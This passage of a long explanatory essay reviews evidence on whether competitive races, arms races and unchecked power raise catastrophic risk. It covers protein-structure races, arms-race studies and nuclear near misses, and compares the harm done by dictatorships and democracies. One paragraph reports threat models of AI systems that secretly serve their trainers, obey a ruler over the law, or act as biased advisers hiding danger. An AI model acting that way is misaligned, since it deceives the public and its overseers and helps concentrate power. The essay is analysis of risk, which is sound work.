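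A slightly more powerful technology has a good chance of deciding a race between two evenly matched players. It matters less in a race among ten, because its owner has to beat nine others. Each player then has less to gain from taking a risk but would still lose everything in a catastrophe.

This argument works only if the prize is small enough. Under Polborn's condition for a stable level of restraint, two is the worst number of players if the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. If the benefit is eight times the harm, four players are worse than two. Most people would say the harm of human extinction outweighs any prize, but a company's leaders might not, especially if they thought that losing the race would also ruin them.

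The Chicago model instead divides a fixed amount of resources among the companies, and each additional company shifts more of the total from safety to speed. Since the same economist worked on both models, the disagreement comes from their different assumptions. Neither result supports a confident claim about how many AI companies there should be.

The models' results are more consistent about the prize. Polborn finds that if a small technical advantage almost guarantees victory, players will drop nearly all restrictions, even when they value winning very little compared with avoiding a catastrophe. This makes a priority race more dangerous than ordinary competition, at least in theory.

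### The race to solve protein structures

The best empirical evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Drug designers use these shapes, and scientists who find an important one first can expect a paper in a leading journal. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied whether competition to publish first lowers the quality of the work.

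The quality of scientific projects is usually hard to compare, but structural biologists upload their results to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure. Hill and Stein combined three of its measures: how detailed the X-ray data is, how well the proposed shape fits data held back for testing, and how often the shape contains physically unlikely angles. The database calculates or checks these scores, so researchers can't inflate them. It also records the dates when each team collected its X-ray data and submitted its structure.

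Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted the structure's citations from facts a scientist would have known at the start, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein, and called this prediction the protein's potential. Their sample contained 20,434 previously unsolved proteins, of which ordinary university and company laboratories solved 16,215.

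They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential proteins were in a race, meaning that a second team had already submitted the same structure when the winner's became public. The rate was about 4 percentage points higher for high-potential proteins, an increase of about 60%. Teams finished the high-potential proteins more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse. If quality follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen low-potential structure would be better than a randomly chosen high-potential one about 69% of the time.

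Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which can make a protein harder to solve, reduced the difference in quality between more and less important proteins by only a tenth. The same scientist also tended to produce worse structures when working on more important proteins, which suggests the difference isn't only due to careless scientists choosing famous proteins. Important proteins could still be harder to solve in ways that these adjustments miss.

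To deal with this, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which had less reason to race. These groups try to solve a wide variety of proteins and share the results publicly. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for both groups, so Hill and Stein could compare how much quality dropped in each, much as Hausman compared the changes at sold and unsold reactors.

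Quality fell by about 0.7 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories and 0.3 in structural-genomics groups, so the estimated effect of competition is a fall of 0.4 standard deviations. The two groups produced structures of similar quality for unimportant proteins. Structural-genomics groups spent more time on important proteins, while ordinary laboratories spent less, and competition accounts for a difference of over four months. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate because structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

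Hill and Stein found less support for the idea that racing lowers quality when they compared proteins that were actually in a race with those that weren't. Working times were shorter, but quality was almost the same. Their explanation is that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which often exists even when no rival turns up. That is plausible, since laboratories work in secret. To get around this problem, they compared human proteins with those of other organisms, because medical interest makes competition over human proteins stronger. Work on the human proteins took about two months less and was 0.2 standard deviations worse. This supports their explanation as long as the work wasn't worse for some other reason. Human proteins are slightly simpler by the available measures, so greater complexity does not seem to be the reason.

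Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with structural biologists and scientists in other fields. They described imaginary research projects and randomly varied how important or competitive each one sounded. The scientists expected more competition on important projects. When a project sounded very competitive, they said they would work faster and do fewer quality-control checks. Because the descriptions were randomized, differences in project difficulty can't explain these answers. Skipping checks is also close to what people fear in AI development. But the scientists were predicting their own behaviour, and they might act differently in practice.

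Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. In a 2019 experiment by Tiokhin and Derex, which Hill and Stein cite, people competed to solve simple research problems. Competition led them to gather less information before answering, much as a scientist might stop collecting data too early. The stakes were small, as in the previous section's experiments on competition and moral behaviour, but this experiment isolates the pressure to be first more directly.

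### Recoverable and unrecoverable haste

The damage to the protein structures was mostly temporary, because other teams went back to important proteins and submitted better versions. The main cost was the duplicated work, and it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. A better structure nearly always requires a new experiment, at about $120,000 for a typical protein. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion after the database opened in 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion allowing for more uncertainty about the cost per experiment.

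Rushed structures did some harm in the meantime. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories lacked the fine detail thought necessary for drug design, and fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure is poor. But the public had a rough structure sooner, and anyone who needed a better one could see from the scores that it was poor and start again.

People can recover from a hasty mistake only if they can notice and correct it before it does lasting damage or leaves them unable to correct it. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would accept a chance of about three in a million. Even in a wartime race, the physicists had time to calculate the risk before the test, but nobody could have corrected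 the mistake afterwards if they had been wrong. Weapons designers did make serious mistakes. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force they had calculated because they had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel.

Whether a mistake is recoverable also affects what people can learn. After seeing enough poor protein structures, the database's managers introduced automatic checks, and journals can ask for better work. People may get no such warning before an unrecoverable mistake, and a long run of recoverable ones may even convince them that haste does little harm. The AI models described above deal with unrecoverable mistakes, since a disaster ends the game for everybody, while Hill and Stein studied recoverable ones.

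None of these empirical studies measured safety failures. The scientists risked producing a blurred picture of a protein, and rushing didn't put them or the public in immediate danger. People might take more care if a mistake could kill them, as Fudenberg and Koh's model would suggest. But they might also first skip the checks that prevent rare disasters, like the imagined reactor owner who neglects a backup system. The 737 MAX may be an example of a fatal rush, but Boeing was trying to keep its customers and could still have sold aircraft if it had finished second.

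On the first of the four tests, the evidence that priority races lower the quality of work is good, particularly because scientists with less reason to race did not show the same fall. The claim that races cause accidents hasn't passed this test. On the second test, the protein data, the survey and the laboratory experiment all indicate that people who fear losing a race take less care, and an effect of 0.4 standard deviations is large enough to matter. However, that estimate comes from one scientific field and measures a loss that other scientists could later repair.

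## Does military rivalry between states lead to war or nuclear accidents?

A government that falls behind a military rival may expect an invasion, so it may accept dangers that it would otherwise refuse. This is one reason Ord counts great-power war as a risk factor. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make a similar argument about AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They expect military competition to push governments towards autonomous weapons and AI-run cyberattacks, and they worry that an accident between automated forces could get out of control before humans could intervene.

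Military rivalry between states could make war more likely, make wars worse, or raise the chance that somebody uses nuclear weapons by mistake. Political scientists have mostly studied whether rivalry makes war more likely, by looking at arms races, in which two hostile states build up their forces against each other.

### Do arms races end in war?

The two world wars seem to support opposite conclusions about arms races. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, thought the arms race had made war inevitable. The peacemakers of 1919 agreed and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. In the 1930s, however, the problem seemed to be that Britain, France and the United States had armed too slowly against Germany, Italy and Japan.

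Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers and estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand. To identify arms races, he multiplied the two growth rates, so that the result would be high only if both sides were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

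Critics found several problems with Wallace's study. He had divided the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, so a single decision to go to war in 1914 could appear in his data as several wars. Multiplying the two sides' growth rates could also make a one-sided buildup look like a race. For example, growth of 25% on one side and 4% on the other gives the same product as growth of 10% on both. Nobody could check how much this mattered, because Wallace had not published the scores for individual disputes.

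Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the coding and the measure, and most of the link between arms buildups and war disappeared. Only three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual buildup (25%) became wars, and almost 77% of the wars began without such a buildup. About 15% of all the disputes became wars, so one would expect roughly two wars among those 12. With so few cases, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

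*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the most controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. Sample also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war within five years. The table includes her test of Diehl's measure on a longer list of disputes involving major powers.

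| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races had no connection with war, a difference as large as the one in Sample's test would appear by chance only about three times in 10,000. But this calculation treats the disputes as independent, and some may belong to the same war.

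Her figures also give a rough idea of how much arms races could contribute to war. If disputes after an arms race had become wars only 8% of the time, there would have been four or five such wars instead of 14, and nearly a third fewer wars in total. The reduction would be this large only if arms races caused the whole difference.

### The disputes that never happened

All of these studies began with disputes, so they could not count the disputes that an arms race had prevented. Suppose that 100 pairs of rival states arm heavily and another 100 pairs don't. The heavily armed pairs are so afraid of each other that they have only 10 disputes, 3 of which become wars. The other pairs have 50 disputes, 5 of which become wars. The heavily armed pairs fight fewer wars, but somebody who looked only at disputes would conclude that arms races are dangerous, because 30% of disputes led to war after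 an arms race and 10% did without one.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by looking for arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found no sign that arms races deterred conflict. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and wars. However, only 13 of the 79 wars in this period followed an arms race, so even if arms races caused all 13, about five in six wars had some other cause.

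### Hostility as a common cause

Two states that claim the same province may build up their armies because they expect to fight over it, and then go to war. In that case the arms race would be a sign of danger rather than a cause of it, and removing the weapons would leave the dispute unresolved.

Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, found a strong link between arms races and war, even after adjusting for what the states were arguing about, their history of disputes, the balance of power between them and the burden of their military spending. These adjustments help, but a history of disputes is only a rough measure of how much two governments distrust each other now.

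Rider, Findley and Diehl's *Just Part of the Game?* (2011) studied arms races within long-running rivalries and found that they made war more likely in "locked-in" rivalries, meaning those with many past disputes. Sample (2012) instead found that buildups made disputes more likely to become wars both between rivals and between other states. The 2011 result fits better with the idea that an arms race makes an already dangerous relationship worse, because if hostility alone explained the wars, arms races should make no difference among equally hostile pairs. But states in locked-in rivalries may race during their most hostile years, and the hostility may cause the wars.

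In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked for research to determine whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. A natural experiment would be the best way to find out, but none of these studies had one. Nioutsikos describes the debate as apparently stuck, and Coe and Dalton (2023) say that scholars have largely neglected arms races since the Cold War.

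Historians can instead look for a mechanism, such as preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. In November 1937, Hitler told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 because its advantage would shrink as other countries rearmed. Hitler already wanted conquest, so the arms race may have affected when he attacked more than whether he did.

The First World War is harder to interpret. Strachan argues in *Arms Races and the Decision to Go to War* that the naval race between Britain and Germany did not itself lead them to war. The two navies were holding joint exercises as the crisis of 1914 began, and German leaders were thinking about a land war, in which British ships hardly mattered to them. Britain entered after Germany invaded Belgium. The arms race on land is more likely to have been a cause, because German generals expected Russia's army to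 become too strong to defeat by about 1917, which gave them a reason to fight sooner.

### Since 1945

The United States and the Soviet Union had the largest arms race in history but never fought each other directly. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, Sample (2002) found that buildups between major powers were no longer clearly linked to war after 1945. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious explanation, but in *Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist John Mueller argues that deterrence was probably unnecessary because the Second World War had already made the prospect of another world war horrifying to those who remembered it. To the extent that he is right, the peace may weaken as those memories fade. If deterrence kept the peace, that peace could last longer, but its failure would be far more destructive.

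In the working paper *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years. When a country raised its military spending by 12%, roughly a typical yearly change, its chance of being in an armed conflict showed no detectable change over the next two or three years. Ten years later, that chance was 2% lower than usual (for example, 49% instead of 50%). They point out that countries often arm because they expect a war, which would make spending look more dangerous than it is, so the true benefit may be larger. Other biases could work in the opposite direction; for example, a country that is getting richer can afford a bigger army and may also become less prone to civil war.

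Most of the conflicts in their data were civil wars, and they measured spending rather than arms races. They also looked at pairs of countries and found no significant effect on direct fighting. They found a reduction in conflict only when they included indirect fighting, such as supporting the other country's enemies, and this result depends on just 61 conflicts.

Their most relevant finding for existential risk may be that a 12% rise in spending was associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year when there was a war. Slightly fewer but deadlier wars could mean a higher risk of extinction. Nuclear arms races are an extreme case. By the mid-1980s the world had around 70,000 warheads, and a war fought with them could have done much more damage than one fought with the handful that existed in 1946.

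### How often do very large wars happen?

Since Napoleon's defeat in 1815, two wars have involved most of the great powers and killed more than ten million people. If such wars begin at random and at a constant rate, then:

chance of at least one war = 1 − e^(−r × t)

Here r is the average number of wars per year, t is the number of years, and e is about 2.718. Two wars in 211 years give a 61% chance of another in the next century. But because this estimate is based on only two wars, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 97%.

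The absence of such wars since 1945 is only weak evidence that their rate has fallen. There were two in the 130 years before 1945. At that rate, one would expect about 1.2 in the following 80 years, with a 29% chance of none.

The peace since 1945 looks more unusual if smaller wars count too. Great powers fought each other at least six times between 1815 and 1945, including in the Crimean War and the Franco-Prussian War. At that rate, the chance of 80 years without such a war is less than 3%. But American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. If that was a great-power war, there has been one since 1945, and the chance of one or none in 80 years is about 12%. Three of the six earlier wars also happened within 11 years, so the wars were probably not independent, and a long gap is less surprising when wars come in clusters.

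Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) tested this more carefully with 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. He found that luck could easily explain the long peace, which would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant evidence of a change. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large once they had started.

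Both were responding to a view that Steven Pinker popularized in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), that war has declined as trade, democracy and attitudes to violence have changed. Their results don't refute this view, because the record since 1945 would look much the same whether the danger of war had halved that year or stayed constant. The length of the peace is therefore not enough to show that great-power war has become unlikely, and anyone who believes it has must rely on arguments about why it would have.

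### Nuclear near misses

Rivals could also start a nuclear war that neither wants. Hendrycks and his co-authors begin with an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, when American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine had lost radio contact, and its crew did not know whether a world war had begun. A ventilator had broken, parts of the vessel had reached 60°C, and some men had fainted. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

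Hendrycks and colleagues write that any other submarine in Cuban waters that day would have fired, but the evidence doesn't justify that certainty. The story became public decades later, mainly through crew members' recollections, which differ on how close anyone came to firing. Even if the captain had fired, American leaders would have had to decide how to respond.

In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a review for the British think tank Chatham House, Patricia Lewis and her co-authors collected 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 in which they judged that somebody came close to using nuclear weapons. In 1979, American officers saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly guessed that the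 report was false. Lewis and her co-authors conclude that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying the rules.

It is tempting to turn such a list into a probability:

chance of nuclear war per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a war

Thirteen cases in about 40 years is roughly one every three years. If each had a one in ten chance of becoming a war, the yearly risk was about 3%. If each had a one in a thousand chance, it was about 0.03%. The world's survival is only weak evidence about which is right. The chance of getting through all 13 cases is about 25% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower one. Survival therefore favors the lower estimate by a factor of about four, but the two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Any estimate based on survival must also account for the fact that nobody would have been left to list the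 cases if one had ended in human extinction.

The individual cases are ambiguous too. An optimist can say that the safeguard on the submarine worked, because the captain needed other officers to agree. A pessimist can reply that the political officer did agree and that Arkhipov was there by luck. Petrov may have prevented a war, but his superiors might also have doubted the warning. The political scientist Scott Sagan has shown how often such safeguards failed in the American nuclear command. A longer list of near misses could mean that a system is dangerous, or that the people running it are good at noticing and reporting mistakes, as they are in aviation.

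Near misses provide better evidence about why rivalry makes mistakes more dangerous. In 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American missile. Relations with the United States were fairly good, and Russian leaders had little reason to expect an attack. Petrov's false alarm, by contrast, came at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. People who think an attack is almost impossible will distrust a warning they might believe during a crisis. A crisis also leads governments to put more weapons on alert, which gives them less time to discover an error.

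### The missile gap and the "AI arms race"

Rivals can also be wrong about whether they are in a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American officials and journalists warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy used this "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped to show that the United States was ahead. It had several dozen intercontinental missiles ready to launch, and the Soviet Union had about four.

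Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use this example in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (2022), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They warn that leaders who wrongly believe a rival is racing may start to race themselves, and that the rival may then start racing in response. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen have a similar worry about AI. They quote a warning by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that America's technological dominance was "under threat", and argue that, whether or not such warnings are correct, a growing sense of an arms race could discourage international cooperation and increase investment in autonomous weapons.

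The missile gap fits this argument only partly. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. But Kennedy's government settled on its large missile force after it knew that the gap was false, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles, including their humiliation over Cuba.

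In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre raises a different objection. He argues that "arms race" is inaccurate because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and because an arms race involves unusually rapid growth in military spending or forces. At the time, AI accounted for less than 1% of the American defence budget. That figure is several years old, and much of the competition in AI is between private companies. Scharre still accepts the concern behind the term, because he thinks military rivals could put AI systems into service before testing them properly.

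People who use the term "race" can reply that avoiding it doesn't stop the other side from racing. Underestimating a rival can also be disastrous, as it was in the 1930s. Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* offers a way to separate the two kinds of mistake. If a country's situation requires a buildup, arming is its best policy, even though the buildup might provoke a war. An arms race makes a country less safe when its government arms more than the situation requires. On this view, the problem with the missile gap was the bad estimate of Soviet strength, and better intelligence was a more useful remedy than avoiding the term.

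The claim that arms races cause war partly passes the first of the four tests. The link between the two holds with better measures and after many adjustments, but nobody has ruled out that hostility causes both. On the second test, most studies that include the years before 1945 find that arms races are associated with more war, though the effect is far smaller than Wallace thought, and the evidence for later years is mixed. The claim that rivalry makes nuclear accidents more likely depends on case studies, which make the mechanism believable but can't measure how much rivalry raises the risk.

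## Do governments with unchecked power do more harm?

Whether a rivalry ends in war depends partly on whether anyone can stop a leader from starting one. A parliament can refuse to fund the war, a court can overrule an order, newspapers can report a failure, and voters or party colleagues can remove the leader. A leader has unchecked power when nobody can do any of these things. Many people who write about AI fear that it will give a few people such power over a country or the whole world, and they cite the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century to show what might follow.

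### How AI writers use the history

Seizing a country normally takes many helpers, including soldiers who follow the plotters' orders and officials who keep working for them, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the helpers' jobs. They worry about military AI systems built to obey a head of state rather than the law, systems that secretly serve whoever trained them, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, describes slower routes to power. For example, a company with a monopoly on advanced AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined, while biased AI advisers keep everybody else from noticing the danger.

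80,000 Hours gives a good deal of weight to the intuition that a handful of people should not control everyone's future. Its secondary argument is historical, and it concedes that this one is less robust. The main example is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. People who are willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and even well-meaning rulers have little reason to keep their promises once nobody can remove them.

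*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were all highly narcissistic and took pleasure in cruelty, and that a similar person in charge of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warnings and threaten rivals. If such a person gained permanent control of the world, that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that societies built on domination, which it calls "Goliaths", create the conditions for their own collapse. In a Guardian interview, *'Self-termination is most likely'* (Carrington, 2025), Kemp says that elites extract more and more wealth, which leaves people poorer and sicker and leads to corruption, infighting and bad decisions. The weakened society then collapses when it is hit by a war, a disease or a change in climate. Kemp blames today's global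 dangers, including AI, on small, secretive and powerful groups. He thinks a citizens' jury with authority over the oil companies would never have let them hide what they knew about climate change.

### Counting the dead

In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not including deaths in battle. He attributed 62 million of these deaths to the Soviet Union and very few to democracies, and concluded that governments kill more people when their power is less constrained.

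Rummel collected published estimates for each country, reliable or not, and chose a figure between the highest and lowest, so a few wild estimates could pull his figure up. Historians who have used the Soviet archives usually put the Soviet toll at well under half of his figure, and Tomislav Dulić found in *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004) that Rummel had greatly exaggerated the killing in communist Yugoslavia. Rummel later raised his worldwide total to 262 million by counting China's great famine as murder and adding some 50 million deaths in European colonies. Counting the famine made dictatorships look worse, but the colonial deaths also made democracies look worse, since some colonial powers had elected governments at home.

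Dictatorships would still account for most of the deaths even if the Soviet figure were cut by three-quarters. But a total can't show that dictatorship caused the deaths. Many of these governments ruled poor countries during civil wars, and poverty and war might have produced both the dictatorships and the killing.

Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) dealt with much of this problem by comparing countries that were all in serious trouble. Harff studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the government or another group in power went on to commit genocide or political mass murder. She looked at how those 35 differed from the rest, using conditions from the year before the killing started.

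Autocracy was one of six conditions that helped separate the two groups. The others included an earlier genocide, little foreign trade, and a ruling elite with an ideology that excluded part of the population. After adjusting for the other conditions, the odds of mass murder were about three and a half times as high under autocracies as under democracies. If a democracy in such a crisis had a 10% chance of mass murder, an otherwise similar autocracy would have about a 28% chance.

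Harff's six conditions together classified 74% of the cases correctly. Always predicting no mass murder would have been right 72% of the time, but would have missed every genocide. Her comparison may understate the benefit of democracy, because stable democracies seldom have civil wars or collapse and so hardly appear among her cases. The democracies that do appear are mostly fragile.

The result also depends on what counts as mass killing. Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago ran similar tests on Rummel's data and on Harff's in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87* (2010). In Rummel's data, autocracies, especially communist ones, were clearly more prone to mass killing. With Harff's narrower list of genocides and political mass murders, the link was not statistically significant.

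Causation could also run the other way, since a government struggling to survive often suspends elections and arrests journalists. Harff's use of conditions from the previous year helps only if the government had not yet begun to prepare. Rwanda is also an awkward case, because its government had legalised opposition parties in 1991 and agreed to share power with the rebels before extremists, who were about to lose power and wanted to keep it, began the genocide of 1994.

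Partial checks may not help much. *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (Christian Davenport and David Armstrong, 2004) examined political imprisonment, torture and killing in 147 countries between 1976 and 1996. Among the less democratic countries, being somewhat more democratic made no difference to repression, which declined only above a fairly high level of democracy. A country that holds elections but has no independent courts might therefore be little safer than one with neither.

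### People who cannot vote

The reign of King Leopold II of Belgium comes close to a natural experiment. At home he was a constitutional monarch, and Belgium widened the right to vote during his reign. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, where no parliament, court or voter could restrain him. His agents took hostages, burned villages and mutilated people to force them to collect rubber, and the population fell by millions. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita contrasts the two governments in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007). The same man ruled both countries at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. However, his and his agents' racism toward the Congolese probably explains part of it.

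Elections evidently protect those who can vote in them, but elected governments have also killed large numbers of foreigners. American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945. Alexander Downes's study of wars between states since 1816, *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), found that democracies were no less likely than other countries to attack enemy civilians, especially when a war was long and costly. Settlers in Australia and the American West often had more say in their government than people in Europe did, and they used it to demand the land of people who had no say.

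The evidence fits better with the idea that leaders avoid harming people who can punish them for it than with the idea that democracy makes leaders kinder, since kinder leaders would protect foreigners as well. This distinction affects how the risk factor should be described.

### Famine and the free press

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen wrote that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. A famine usually kills a small share of the population, and a government can prevent one fairly cheaply by giving poor people work or food. An elected government has to do so, because newspapers will report the hunger and voters will punish the government if it fails to act. A dictator may not find out about the hunger, since local officials are afraid to report bad news.

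Sen mainly compares India and China. India's last catastrophic famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. After independence, India had droughts and crop failures but no famine on that scale. China's famine of 1959–61 killed about 30 million people, with estimates ranging from 15 million to 45 million.

Research on the Chinese famine supports Sen's account of how unchecked power does harm. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared calculated in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that China had produced enough food in 1959 to avoid mass starvation. Death rates were higher in places that grew more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect from a crop failure. The government had set each area's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took too much when the harvest fell. James Kung and Shuo Chen found in *The Tragedy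 of the Nomenklatura* (2011) that provincial leaders who were close to promotion into the top ranks of the Communist Party took more grain from their peasants. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in the summer of 1959, before the worst of the famine, Mao dismissed him and the party began a campaign against people who agreed with him.

Sen's rule has several disputed exceptions. *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (Rubin 2009) discusses Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. All three had elected governments, and some people starved in each. A defender of Sen can answer that the deaths were few by historical standards, or that Malawi and Niger were barely functioning democracies. The second answer risks making the rule true by definition, which it would be if a famine is enough to show that a democracy was not functioning. Sudan is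 a harder case for Sen's defenders, because it had an elected government when famine killed about 250,000 people in 1988. However, most of the victims lived in the south, where the government was fighting rebels and had few votes to lose.

Jean Drèze and Sen also pointed out in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India did much worse than China at preventing ordinary malnutrition and disease. They calculated that India's higher normal death rate caused more deaths every eight years than the entire Chinese famine. Elections seem to protect people best from sudden, visible disasters.

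The Chinese famine also suggests that rulers can do great harm when their power is secure. No rival army threatened Mao in 1959, and he was secure enough to ignore the people who were starving. A ruler with permanent power would be even more secure. However, permanent power might weaken one motive for harm. 80,000 Hours notes that dictators repress people partly because they are afraid of losing power, so rulers who could never lose it would have less reason to torture dissidents. Harff's cases lend this some support, since all of the mass murders she studied happened when somebody was challenging the government or it had just collapsed.

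### Dictators and war

In a personalist dictatorship, one leader controls appointments and policy, whereas in some other dictatorships, senior party members or generals can remove the leader. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how often different types of government started military disputes between 1946 and 1999. Civilian dictatorships in which the party could hold its leader to account were no more likely to start disputes than democracies, while personalist regimes were considerably more likely to. Military juntas were also more likely than democracies to start disputes, which Weeks attributes to officers' greater readiness to see force as the answer.

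Defeat is also less dangerous for a personalist leader. Argentina's junta removed its leader, General Galtieri, within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982. Saddam Hussein suffered far greater losses in Kuwait in 1991 but stayed in power for another 12 years, until a foreign army removed him. A leader who expects to survive a lost war has less reason to avoid a risky one, particularly if his advisers are afraid to tell him how likely he is to lose.

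Weeks adjusted for differences such as military strength and alliances, but countries in dangerous regions may still be more likely both to fall under one person's control and to fight. *Making It Personal* (2014), a later study by Weeks and Christopher Way, found that personalist regimes were also more likely to seek nuclear weapons, which makes the earlier finding more relevant to existential risk.

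The best causal evidence that unchecked leaders make a difference comes from *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005), an economics paper on 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of these deaths was close to random, so a systematic change in economic growth afterward would be evidence that leaders affect growth. Growth changed sharply after the deaths of autocrats, particularly those with few constraints on their power, and hardly at all after the deaths of democratic leaders.

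The changes went in both directions, since some autocrats had been holding their countries back and others had been better than their successors. Unchecked power therefore seems to make a country's fate depend more on who holds it. Althaus and Baumann likewise name rulers such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, who had great power and used it fairly well. Good and bad rulers might balance out in their effects on economic growth, but good rulers can't make up for a bad one who causes a permanent catastrophe.

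### Does power corrupt, or attract the corrupt?

Careful selection of leaders might be enough if power attracts cruel people, but only checks on power would work if it corrupts ordinary people. Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent people are overrepresented among leaders, but they acknowledge that their evidence is weak. Historians look harder for signs of cruelty in rulers who killed millions, and may overlook them in rulers who did well. Extremist ideologies or political instability might also explain the killing better than personality does.

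Laboratory experiments can test whether power itself changes behavior by giving it to people at random. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015) reports experiments in which some participants decided how to divide real money between themselves and their followers. These leaders could increase their own pay by choosing a division that reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 participants and several rounds, people who scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Powerful leaders with high testosterone behaved worst, but this result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

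The experiment shows that ordinary people will quickly take advantage of others when nothing prevents it. It does not prove that power changed anybody's character, because a leader with more options also has more opportunities to be selfish. The sums were also small, and no participant had to fear a coup or had experienced years of flattery, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary people would order a massacre if they held real power.

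People used to cite the Stanford prison experiment. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. Some guards became so abusive that he ended the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. Zimbardo concluded that the role had overwhelmed their personalities. But in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier found from the archives that the experimenters had told the guards what results they hoped for and had urged reluctant guards to be tougher. The experiment also had no comparison group. When Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a mock prison for the BBC without such coaching, the guards were hesitant and the prisoners overthrew them.

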